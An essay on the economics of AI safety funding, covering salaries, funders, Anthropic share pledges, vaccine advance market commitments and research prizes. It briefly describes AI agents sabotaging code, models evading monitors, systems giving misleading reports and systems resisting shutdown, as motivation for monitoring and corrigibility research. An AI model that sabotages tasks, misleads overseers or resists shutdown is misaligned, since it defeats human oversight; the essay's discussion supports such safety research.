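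Resolution's salaries seem to depend more on what workers could earn elsewhere than on the value of their research. A level 3 engineer earns 40 percent less if she works remotely. Some of that difference may reflect the benefits of working in person, but Berkeley also has high living costs and many AI companies nearby.

Resolution uses one pay scale for everyone, including philosophers and engineers. Few philosophers could get $1 million from a company, so Resolution probably pays some of them more than it needs to. A separate scale would save money but might cause resentment.

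At launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and a later advertisement on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* mentions more than 60 within six months. The UK institute spends about £660,000, or $880,000, per technical employee. At that rate, 60 people would use up the base grant in about two years and the full $160 million in three. Sixty people would equal a tenth of Stephen McAleese's count of technical safety researchers worldwide, but some of Resolution's staff already worked in the field, so it would add fewer new researchers than that.

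### More projects than people

Coefficient says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a lack of money no longer explains the missing jobs in the first section's example. In most labor markets, employers who can't fill their posts raise pay until they can, so the shortage of people may mean only that salaries are too low. Coefficient's call for higher pay is consistent with this explanation.

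How much higher pay would help depends on the elasticity of supply, e. If a field's wage bill grows by a factor G, then roughly

jobs grow by a factor of G^(e/(1+e)), and pay by a factor of G^(1/(1+e)).

If the wage bill grows sixfold, as Coefficient's commitments have, the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of labor supply. With an elasticity of 4, the field ends up with 4.2 times as many jobs at 43 percent higher pay. With an elasticity of 0.25, it gets only 43 percent more jobs, and pay rises to 4.2 times its old level. The actual wage bill has probably grown more slowly than the commitments, since grants also pay for computing power and many cover several years.

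Funders have many applicants. In 2026, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applications in its first round. These numbers are compatible with Coefficient's statement if most applicants fall short of what funders want. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had been somewhat surprised at how few excellent technical projects it found ready for funding.

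But Favaloro also wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the spending, and Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its work. This shortage can look like a lack of money to an applicant who waits months for an answer, and like a lack of talent to a funder that has no time to investigate unknown people. Researchers can't determine from rejection rates which of the three is scarce.

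Funders are also trying to increase the supply of researchers. BlueDot's career transition grants pay people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. By November it had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000. Coefficient gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Paul Romer criticized subsidizing only the demand for scientists. These grants avoid that mistake, but newcomers need time to become senior researchers.

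### Donations and Anthropic's share price

The next large source of money may be the AI companies' own shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, for a stock market listing the next day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three kinds of giving that depend on those shares:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund.
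- About half of its staff take part in a donation program. TechCrunch estimated their pledges at $23 billion when the shares were at $95. The company adds up to three shares for each one pledged, which would bring in another $53 billion.
- The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their own shares, but Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The value of these promises has changed quickly. In October, Sataua valued the founders' pledge at the last price before the listing (*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). At the IPO price of $83 a share, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The table multiplies the same number of shares by later prices. The November 24 price comes from Faridi (*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026), and the December price comes from EconoTimes (*Anthropic's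 ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 | $94 billion | $150 billion |
| November 24, low | $75.61 | $64 billion | $102 billion |
| December 4, close | $91.88 | $78 billion | $124 billion |

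The Public Benefit Fund lost $30 billion in value between the opening price and the low five days later, about 16 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. The loss eliminated no jobs because Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending the fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait longer for most of theirs.

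The fund could also grow faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to it each time the company's value rises by half. If the price went from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the full amount, the fund would grow from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Staff may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Anthropic's first gifts included $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. But even a small share would transform the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Five percent of that would equal the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

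Coefficient says it is expanding the field partly so that organizations will be ready to use these new donations well, though it does not know how much will arrive or when. If the donations fall short, more organizations will compete for Coefficient's grants, as happened when FTX collapsed in 2022. Anthropic is very different from FTX, which had lost its customers' money, but jobs that depend on the price of one company's shares are still insecure.

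Suppose new donors give $1 billion a year in Anthropic shares, and the recipients hire 2,000 people at a full cost of $500,000 each. A 32 percent fall in the share price, like the one in November, would leave them $320 million short, the cost of 640 jobs. Charities can reduce this risk by selling donated shares as soon as they receive them and keeping a reserve.

A high share price also makes researchers more expensive. If the shares rise by 50 percent, the pay of the company researcher with a $370,000 salary and $600,000 a year in equity goes from $970,000 to $1.27 million, an increase of 31 percent. If nonprofits had to raise pay by the same proportion, a 50 percent increase in donations would let them hire only about 15 percent more people.

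Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on what the AI companies are worth. One advantage is that if share prices rise because AI is advancing quickly, the money for safety grows along with the danger. But a serious accident could make share prices collapse just when safety work is most valuable.

Donors who own AI shares may also hesitate to support work that would lower the value of those shares, such as a campaign to stop the training of more powerful models. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from it. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies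 or their employees.

### Would a second large funder help?

Suppose a good funder mistakenly rejects 30 percent of the projects that deserve money. If it is the only funder, none of those projects goes ahead. If a second funder judges deserving projects independently and makes the same proportion of mistakes, only 9 percent of them will be rejected by both. Doubling the first funder's budget would not help the projects it had misjudged.

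More funders also mean more chances to support something harmful, such as safety research that mainly makes models more capable. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that at least one of n funders will do so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each funder independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two funders and 40 percent with ten. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to prefer a few large funders to dozens, or to have funders share their assessments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now asks a panel of outside organizations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants.

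A single expert funder can also see which projects overlap, and it can move quickly. Resolution got its grant six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient approved Tsimerman's in 12 days. Lightcone Commons, which pools money from several donors and has 15 part-time evaluators, closed applications for its first round in August 2026 and had published no results by November.

Coefficient's size brings only modest savings in staff. It expects to give about $13 million in 2026 for each person working on AI safety there, based on Manifund's count of 75. The other funders also average about $13 million per person, but this falls to about $10 million without the OpenAI Foundation, where a team of three accounts for $250 million. A second large funder would therefore probably cost little extra to run.

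The OpenAI Foundation is the closest to becoming a major funder of AI safety, but it has no application process for that work. It also owns part of OpenAI, so a group that planned to criticize the company would probably seek funding elsewhere. Anthropic's founders could create another major funder. If they gave away 10 percent of their pledged shares each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.2 billion a year at the December 4 share price.

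New funders would not be fully independent if they hired their staff from existing ones. The OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on diseases, and Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences, another funder in Manifund's table. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might at first slow down existing ones by hiring their staff. Training people from other fields would take longer, but those people would be more likely to disagree with Coefficient.

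### Does the field have too much money?

Some critics in the AI industry think fears about safety are exaggerated, so they see little use for any of this money. Other critics accept the danger but think donors give plenty to research groups and too little to groups that campaign for laws. American law partly explains the imbalance, because private foundations cannot pay for election campaigns and face strict limits on lobbying. Some money reaches political groups in other ways. For example, Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

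Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." A funder that must spend much more each year may accept weaker projects or pay more for the same researchers. Higher salaries may also attract people who care little about safety, though these people may still do useful work.

Whether the field has too much money depends on what the last dollars achieve. An extra $100 million would be worth its cost to Americans if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 34 million. But a philanthropist who values all lives equally should set a higher standard, because the same money could save lives elsewhere. Charity evaluators commonly estimate that preventing malaria saves a life for around $5,000, so $100 million could save about 20,000 people. Safety work would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 400,000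 to save as many people now alive, on average. A new research team might achieve that, but a pay rise for existing researchers probably wouldn't unless it kept several of the best from leaving.

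## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

Donors who support AI safety mostly use push funding. In an advance market commitment, which is a form of pull funding, funders make a binding promise to buy or subsidize a product that meets a set specification. The best-known example started in 2009, with $1.5 billion from five governments and the Gates Foundation for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

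### The hold-up problem

A drug company has to pay for research and a factory before it can sell any vaccine. Once that money is spent, the company is better off accepting any price above the cost of making another dose than selling nothing. A large buyer such as an aid agency can use this to bargain the price down. Companies expect this, so they build smaller factories or none at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

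Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, modeled the bargain between a company and a donor that buys vaccines for a poor country. In simplified form, the company invests only if

βS + F ≥ I.

Here I is the cost of the research and the factory, and S is what the vaccine is worth to the donor beyond its production cost. The company keeps the share β of S after bargaining, and F is any subsidy promised beforehand. Suppose I is $300 million, S is $500 million, and the company and the donor split S equally. Without a subsidy, the company would get $250 million and lose $50 million on its investment, so it does not invest, although the vaccine is worth $200 million more than it costs to develop and produce. With a promised subsidy of $50 million, the company breaks even and invests.

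The promise works only if the donor cannot take it back. If the donor could spend the fund on something else after the company had built its factory, the subsidy would become one more thing to bargain over. In the model, a promise the donor can take back gives the company no reason to invest.

The design of the subsidy also affects how much capacity companies build. Suppose donors pay $3.50 for each dose until a fund runs out. A company with no competitors can eventually collect the whole fund with a small factory, and a larger one would only collect it sooner. If the unspent money earns interest for the company, it loses nothing by waiting, so the fund gives it no reason to expand. Kremer and colleagues found that donors can do better by giving each company a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promises.

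### The contract

Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for lower-income countries, ran the program. UNICEF signed the supply contracts on its behalf. The terms are in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011).

The specification required a vaccine to cover the strains that cause at least 60 percent of serious infections in the target region, including three that were especially common in Gavi's countries. It had to work in children under two, require no more than three doses in the first year of life, and last at least 24 months in a refrigerator. It also needed approval from the World Health Organization (WHO).

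An independent committee decided whether a vaccine qualified, and nobody could appeal its decisions. The committee could relax the specification if no manufacturer was able to meet it in time, but could never make it stricter. This protected companies that had invested in meeting the original specification.

Manufacturers received $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 after their share of the subsidy ran out. At the $3.50 ceiling, the donors' fund paid half of the initial $7, and Gavi and the receiving country paid the other half. The country contributed only about 20 cents a dose, but requiring this payment tested whether it wanted the vaccine.

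In return for the subsidy, each manufacturer promised a fixed number of doses a year for ten years. The target for all manufacturers together was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised Q doses a year was entitled to

$1.5 billion × Q / 200 million.

Each additional million doses of yearly supply therefore earned $7.5 million.

The World Bank collected the donors' grants and signed the agreement as payer for up to the full $1.5 billion. English law governs the agreement, and disputes go to arbitration in The Hague. But Gavi and the World Bank could together suspend payments if they decided that the program was irreparably failing to meet its objectives.

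### Thirty million doses a year

The British company GSK and the American company Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, which entitled it to $225 million. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* confirms both figures.

At $3.50 a dose, $225 million subsidizes about 64 million doses, or 21 percent of the 300 million that each company promised over ten years. If the price then stayed at the ceiling, each company would receive

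300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1,275 million,

an average of $4.25 a dose.

Only about 7 percent of the $1,275 million was guaranteed. UNICEF had to order 20 percent of the promised yearly supply in the first year, 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, a total of 13.5 million doses worth $94.5 million at $7 each. The companies still carried most of the risk that countries would order less than expected.

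A later deal suggests that this risk affected the price. Pfizer cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40 in 2013, and then to $3.30 starting in 2014. In exchange, Gavi gave a financial guarantee for 80 percent of the doses due from 2013 to 2015.

| Signed | Manufacturer | Doses a year | Share of the fund | Initial price after subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
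| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40 |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

These contracts cover 175 million doses a year and $1,312.5 million of the fund. UNICEF held back part of the supply in each round to attract new manufacturers, but the first new manufacturer, the Serum Institute, did not sign until the program's last year.

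### What the commitment achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine and receiving more than 160 million doses a year, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020). By 2018, nearly half of the children in Gavi's countries were getting it, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The economists estimate a total of more than 150 million children immunized and 700,000 lives saved.

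The estimated 700,000 lives saved include children who would have received the vaccine without an advance market commitment. To judge the commitment's effect, the economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage, and shortages were less severe.

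For each year after the vaccines' introduction, the economists calculated

(P − R) · w · N.

P is the pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in Gavi's countries divided by its worldwide coverage, w. R is the same ratio for the rotavirus vaccine, and N is the number of infants in Gavi's countries. If P were 0.9, R were 0.5, w were 40 percent and N were 75 million, the difference for that year would be 12 million children. Adding up the actual figures for each year gave 67 million children, who would have lost more than 12 million years of healthy life without the faster rollout.

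If the commitment caused the whole difference, it bought a year of healthy life for roughly $185. That estimate counts the manufacturers' shares of the fund, $1.3 billion, and another $0.9 billion for the about 200 million doses that the 67 million children needed, at $3.50 per dose for the vaccine and $1 for delivery. WHO called a program highly cost-effective if a year of healthy life cost less than a country's GDP per person, which averaged $1,638 in Gavi's countries when the program began. The commitment would meet that standard even if it caused only 7 percent of the difference. But a donor who could save a year of healthy life for $150 elsewhere should have spent the money there.

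The comparison with rotavirus is weak evidence of cause and effect. The two diseases differ, and governments may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more. Kremer and his two coauthors, who all helped design the program, acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual. Gavi's final evaluation compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others, including rotavirus, and concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage but that demand might have been high even without it.

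The evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. This isn't surprising, because a pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries had been on the market since 2000, and versions that covered the strains common in poorer countries were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledges. The main remaining task was to build enough factory capacity. The pilot therefore suggests that a purchase promise can increase the supply of a nearly finished product, but it provides little evidence on whether companies would respond to such a promise by starting research that may take 15 years and fail.

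A commitment to buy a product that is still years away would have to be larger, since it has to pay for research as well as factories. It would also be harder to write, because nobody knows what the product will look like. Kremer and colleagues argue that the buying countries' own contribution matters more in this case. If a vaccine meets the specification but turns out to be of little use, countries can decline to pay their part, and donors then owe nothing.

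### Did the manufacturers get too much?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has been one of the program's main critics. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that 82 percent of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GSK, two large companies that already had vaccines in development. The paper argues that the designers set the price without knowing enough about production costs, and that the companies made more profit than was needed to get them to take part.

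Later prices give this argument some support. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to about $3, and the Serum Institute agreed to $2. The Serum Institute will receive an average of $2.75 a dose, including its share of the subsidy, compared with $4.25 under the first contracts at the ceiling price.

Kremer and colleagues reply that production cost is the wrong measure, because a company also has to recover the cost of its factory and may fear that a low price for Gavi will lead richer countries to demand discounts. They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less than $3.50. But the designers did not know this in 2009, and offering too little could have left children without the vaccine.

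The economists calculated how large that danger had to be to justify the higher price. Each dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life. Let h be the years of healthy life that a dollar buys in other health programs, and f the chance that companies refuse an offer of $2. A designer should prefer $2 to $3.50 only if

f ≤ 1.5h / (0.063 − 3.55h).

The numerator is the value of the $1.50 saved on each dose, and the denominator is the net health benefit lost if the companies refuse. If a year of healthy life costs $1,638 elsewhere, the designer should offer $2 only if the chance of refusal is below 1.5 percent. If it costs $150, that chance can be as high as 25 percent. The case for the higher price is therefore strong only when the money has no very good alternative use.

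Better information might also have allowed a lower price without more risk. MSF wants future contracts to require manufacturers to reveal their costs. Competition could have had the same effect, but according to Gavi's evaluation, the commitment was relatively ineffective at promoting it, probably because the Serum Institute entered the market so late and because of how the subsidy worked.

The high price did not prevent shortages either. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses from 2012 to 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. It blames early demand forecasts that were too low, because the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. But according to Gavi's evaluation, the forecasts were structurally optimistic, which reduced manufacturers' confidence. Either way, the companies had good reason to be cautious, since UNICEF had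 guaranteed so few orders.

### Covid vaccines and antibiotics

Governments made much firmer promises during the Covid pandemic. The US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized its vaccine. The price of $20 a dose was far higher than Gavi's $7, and the contract guaranteed the entire order. The government also signed it when the danger was obvious and voters wanted a vaccine. If Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, as Shulman and Thornley's source estimates, the contract was worth its cost if it prevented 1/8,000 of that loss.

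Unlike VaxGen under Project BioShield, Pfizer could pay for development out of its own funds. The wait for payment was also short, which makes pull funding much cheaper.

Gavi used an advance market commitment again for COVAX, an international program to buy Covid vaccines. Before regulators had approved a vaccine, it announced $2 billion to guarantee orders for developing countries. Itad, a consultancy that evaluated the program, describes strategic and operational problems after doses started to arrive in early 2021. A fund that is still collecting donations probably cannot place binding orders as early as a rich government can, and early buyers have an advantage in a shortage.

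Antibiotics pose a different problem, because paying for each dose rewards companies for selling more of a drug that should be used sparingly. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that doctors use often, so doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve for infections that nothing else can cure. Its sales are therefore low despite its high value to the public. According to Senator Bennet's office (2026), many companies working on new antibiotics have gone bankrupt in recent years and stopped making them. The office also cites an estimate that investing $63 billion a year in antibiotic research and access worldwide would produce $1.7 trillion a year in benefits, or about $27 for each dollar.

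Under the PASTEUR Act, a bill before the US Congress, the government would pay a fixed annual subscription for access to an important new antibiotic, instead of paying for the volume used. The AMR Action Fund puts the subscription at $75 million to $300 million a year, depending on how innovative and useful the drug is. The bill would provide $6 billion in total, enough to support two drugs for ten years at the highest rate or eight at the lowest.

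Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times. As of early 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on it, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. A company can't borrow against a bill that may never pass, so the proposal has probably created few jobs in antibiotic research.

### Buying an AI monitor in advance

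Advance market commitments also exist outside medicine. Frontier, a $925 million commitment launched in 2022, pays companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. A more stable climate is a public good, as is a lower risk of extinction, but Frontier can pay by the ton, while most AI safety work has no such unit. A commitment for that work would still need a specification of what it will pay for, a judge of whether the work meets it, and a payer whom companies believe.

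A specification for a tool that monitors AI agents might require it to alert a person when an agent tries to do something harmful, such as sabotaging the software it is supposed to write. The tool might have to catch at least 99 percent of harmful attempts in a secret set of tests, raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 harmless tasks, and add less than 5 percent to the cost of running the agent. It might also have to work on models from several companies.

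The judge could check these numbers. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor misses fewer than a fraction p of attempts, a tester needs about

n = 3 / p

tests without a single miss. That is 300 tests for a miss rate of 1 percent and 300,000 for a miss rate of 1 in 100,000.

Passing the tests would prove less about a monitor than a successful trial proves about a vaccine. A vaccine that protects 10,000 children in a trial will probably protect the next million, but a monitor that catches 300 simulated attempts at sabotage may miss the first real one if a more capable model uses a method the testers never thought of. The judge would therefore need to keep inventing attacks and repeat the tests whenever a company released a new model. Ten testers at $500,000 a year each would cost $25 million over five years. The UK AI Security Institute has people with the right skills, but it depends on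 AI companies for access to their models.

Gavi had to pay for factories, but another copy of a monitor costs almost nothing to produce, so the payment would have to work differently. A fund could pay for use, for example $4 million a year for each frontier AI company that runs an approved monitor on all its agents. Five companies would use up $100 million in five years. Because the monitor has to be updated for new models, this would resemble an antibiotic subscription more than a one-time purchase.

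The buyer's contribution would also be a poor test of quality. A country that pays 20 cents for a vaccine dose wants it to work, because its own children benefit. An AI company gets only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and may prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts its agents. Its willingness to pay $1 million a year toward a monitor would show that the monitor was convenient or prevented ordinary product failures. The judge would have to decide whether the monitor also made a catastrophe less likely.

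Finding a credible payer may be easier than finding a good judge. A donor could put $100 million in a locked account controlled by a bank, which would have to pay when the judge approved a monitor. A revocable pledge of Anthropic shares would be far less convincing. Governments can pay too, but they seldom promise money for products that do not exist yet. One designer of the pneumococcal commitment says in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that governments are used to buying existing products.

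The published proposals for AI safety are less detailed than Gavi's contract, and none appears to be a full advance market commitment with a price, a quantity, a judge and a payer. ZEW, a German economic research institute, has proposed that the European Union make fixed payments when developers reach verifiable safety milestones. It suggests using adversarial tests and public comparisons between systems to measure factual accuracy and the prevention of harm. These payments reward reaching a standard, so they are closer to prizes than to a promise to buy a product. *Pulling on AI safety with money* also argues for pull funding for AI safety and notes that almost nobody seems to have written about the idea.

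Pull funding suits only part of the field. According to the Center for Global Development, a research group, it works well when funders know what they need but not who is best placed to supply it. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney applies similar conditions to AI and adds that a solution should be easy to verify. A monitor roughly meets these conditions, but research into whether advanced AI systems might hide their goals does not, because nobody can specify the answer in advance and a warning that turns out to be wrong may still have been worth investigating.

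### How a promise becomes a salary

A purchase promise raises pay or creates jobs only if companies hire people before they receive the money. Suppose 20 people could build the monitor in two years at a total cost of $20 million, with a 25 percent chance of success. If the company spends the money at the start and its investors want a return of 10 percent a year, the break-even formula from the section on BARDA gives a payment of

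$20 million × 1.1² / 0.25 = $97 million.

A promise worth $100 million on the day a monitor passes its tests would therefore be just enough to attract investors. If the fund paid in yearly installments over five years, the payments would have to total more than $100 million.

The promise makes each worker's skill more valuable to her employer. An engineer who raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point adds $1 million to the company's expected income, although the public benefit of her work hasn't increased. The company now earns part of the social value of her work, so it and its rivals can afford to pay her much more.

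Several companies may respond at once. If four teams enter and each has a 25 percent chance of winning the contract, the promise creates 80 jobs, and investors spend $80 million before the funder pays anything. But three of the teams then fail, and 60 people must find other work. Workers may ask for higher pay to accept that risk. Some of the 80 may also have largely duplicated each other's work.

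Only organizations that can raise money from investors can compete for such a promise. A small nonprofit usually cannot borrow $20 million against a one-in-four chance of success. Funders could cover part of the early costs with grants. The Serum Institute received substantial funding of this kind before it won its share of Gavi's money.

Like the demand for auditors, the promise could draw people away from other safety research. The field would then produce more monitors but might do less to understand the systems they monitor.

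Nobody seems to have published data on how the pneumococcal commitment affected wages or jobs. The commitment paid for supply and did not visibly speed up research, so it probably created more work in factories than in laboratories. If a third of GSK's first $225 million went to wages, that would pay for about 75 jobs at $100,000 a year over the ten-year contract. GSK may have filled some of those jobs with existing employees.

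## Prizes for AI safety work

Unlike an advance market commitment, a prize does not require the funder to buy anything after paying for a result. Several organizations have offered prizes for AI safety work since 2022, mostly small ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is now offering between $5 million and $20 million for inspections in which frontier AI companies help check one another's security.

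### What the funder has to know

The economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983). The best choice depends largely on what the funder knows. With a patent, the funder doesn't need to know what an invention is worth, because customers show this by paying for it, so patents are little help for safety work that has no customers. A contract suits a funder who knows whom to hire, and it lets the funder decide how many teams work on the problem. A prize suits a funder who can recognize success but doesn't know who can achieve it, because only researchers who think they have a good idea will enter.

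The drawback is that too many may enter. Suppose a solution is worth B to society, and each team that tries has an independent chance p of finding one. The nth team adds

p · (1 − p)^(n−1) · B

to the expected benefit, because its success matters only if all the others fail. But if n teams compete for a prize R and all have the same chance of winning it, each expects to receive

R · [1 − (1 − p)^n] / n.

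Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to society (B), and each team costs $1 million and has a 25 percent chance of finding it (p). The best number of teams is four, because a fifth would add only about $790,000 in expected value. A $10 million prize would attract nine teams. They would find a solution 92 percent of the time, but after their costs the expected net benefit would be only about $250,000, compared with $2.8 million from contracts with four teams. A $6 million prize would also attract exactly four teams, so the best prize can be well below the social value of the result. But the funder would need to know the costs and the odds to choose that figure.

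### Contests for ideas

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge." ARC's example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the video may still show the diamond in place, although the system's internal calculations may reflect that it is gone. ARC wanted ways to train the system to report what those calculations imply rather than what a person watching the video would believe.

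Contestants proposed training methods, and ARC's researchers looked for counterexamples, situations in which a method could still produce a misleading report. ARC received 197 proposals. It paid $5,000 to $20,000 for 32 of them and $1,000 each for 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. No proposal solved the problem, and ARC's own research soon moved to a different approach. The contest also helped find people. According to Bergal (2023), in *April 2023*, the Long-Term Future Fund spent $72,000 on a research and networking retreat for the winners.

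AI Alignment Awards then offered prizes for work on goal misgeneralization and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns an unintended goal because it went together with the intended one during training. The corrigibility contest asked particularly how to design a system that does not resist being shut down. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards — Shutdown Problem Contest*. The organizers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but warned that most prizes would be $1,000 to $20,000. They received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000.

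At least one entry led to further research. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also wrote with Carl Shulman about government spending to prevent catastrophes, developed his entry on shutdown into a journal article. He and several colleagues later tested a related training method on small AI agents in simple simulations. This research is a useful result for a contest of this size, but it does not show that any frontier company uses the method.

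A third contest, SafeBench, was for finished benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the contest attracted nearly 100 entries and paid $250,000 to eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each. Cybench, which won one of the $50,000 prizes, measures hacking ability, and Anthropic has used it to test its models. The prize may have had little to do with Anthropic's use of Cybench, since its creators had published it before the contest closed.

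| Contest | Total paid | Entries | Entries paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $274,000 | 197 | 56 | about $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $57,000–$101,000 | 118 | 12 | about $480–$860 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | nearly 100 | 8 | about $2,500 |

At $100 an hour, or roughly $200,000 a year, the average payment would cover 14 hours of work on an entry to ARC's contest, 5 to 9 hours for AI Alignment Awards and 25 hours for SafeBench. A few days may be enough to write up an idea, but few people could build a good benchmark in 25 hours. Most SafeBench entrants must have had other reasons to do the work, such as a university salary or the hope of a publication.

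### A 5 percent chance of winning

A larger prize could pay for longer projects, but it would have to be very large. Someone who could earn $200,000 a year and has a 5 percent chance of winning breaks even on a year's work only if the prize is

$200,000 / 0.05 = $4 million.

That is 80 times the largest award in any of these three contests. It is also too little for anyone who dislikes risk. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is equally valuable to her. If she has savings W, gives up a salary w and wins with probability p, the prize must then be at least

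W · [(1 + w/W)^(1/p) − 1].

The table shows what this means for the same salary and the same chance of winning.

| Savings | Smallest prize worth a year's work |
|---|---|
| $5 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | $11 million |
| $1 million | $37 million |
| $300,000 | $8.2 billion |

The last row is not meant literally, because a young researcher can count on future earnings as well as her savings. But a bank is unlikely to lend her a year's living expenses against those earnings, so she may be unable to enter even if she wants to take the risk.

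Employees of frontier companies have another reason not to enter, since a $16,000 prize is less than a week's pay for someone who earns $1 million a year. Delaney suggests that funders could limit some prizes to work done outside these companies, because independent, academic and nonprofit researchers will care more about the money.

### Paying for finished work

The Corrigibility Research Fund started in 2026 with a plan to award at least $200,000 that year, about half in grants and half in prizes for completed research. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, manages the fund as an unpaid volunteer. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (Harms, 2026) states that researchers do not have to apply for a prize. Harms looks for good work on websites where safety researchers publish, and anyone can suggest a candidate.

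The fund accepts mathematical theory, experiments on existing models and clear summaries of earlier research, as long as the work improves understanding of corrigibility. The same piece can win more than once, and Harms intends to reward work from earlier years if the fund continues. Work that would notably speed up AI capabilities is not eligible.

According to Manifund, the fund paid $27,000 for finished work in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and hoped to pay at least $60,000 in December. The $75,000 paid by September would cover four and a half months of a $200,000 salary. It is too early to know whether AI developers will use any of the winning research.

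Paying afterward lets the funder read the work before deciding what it is worth, but it gives the researcher more uncertainty than an ordinary contest does. She doesn't know the size of the prize when she starts, and the fund may not exist when she finishes. Harms warns that the fund's long-term finances are not guaranteed. A small fund of this kind probably rewards people who would have done the work anyway, at least until it has paid out for several years and researchers come to expect the money.

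### Selling the chance of a prize

Impact certificates let researchers get paid before a prize is awarded. A researcher sells investors a certificate that entitles them to any prize her project later wins, and she lives on their money while she works. If a funder decides the finished work was valuable, it pays whoever holds the certificate.

An investor can spread the risk over many projects. Someone who buys 100 certificates, each with an independent 5 percent chance of winning, has only a 0.6 percent chance of winning nothing. If the investor wants a return of 10 percent and the prize arrives after a year, a prize of $4.4 million would cover the researcher's $200,000 salary. Without an investor, a researcher with savings of $1 million would require a prize of $37 million.

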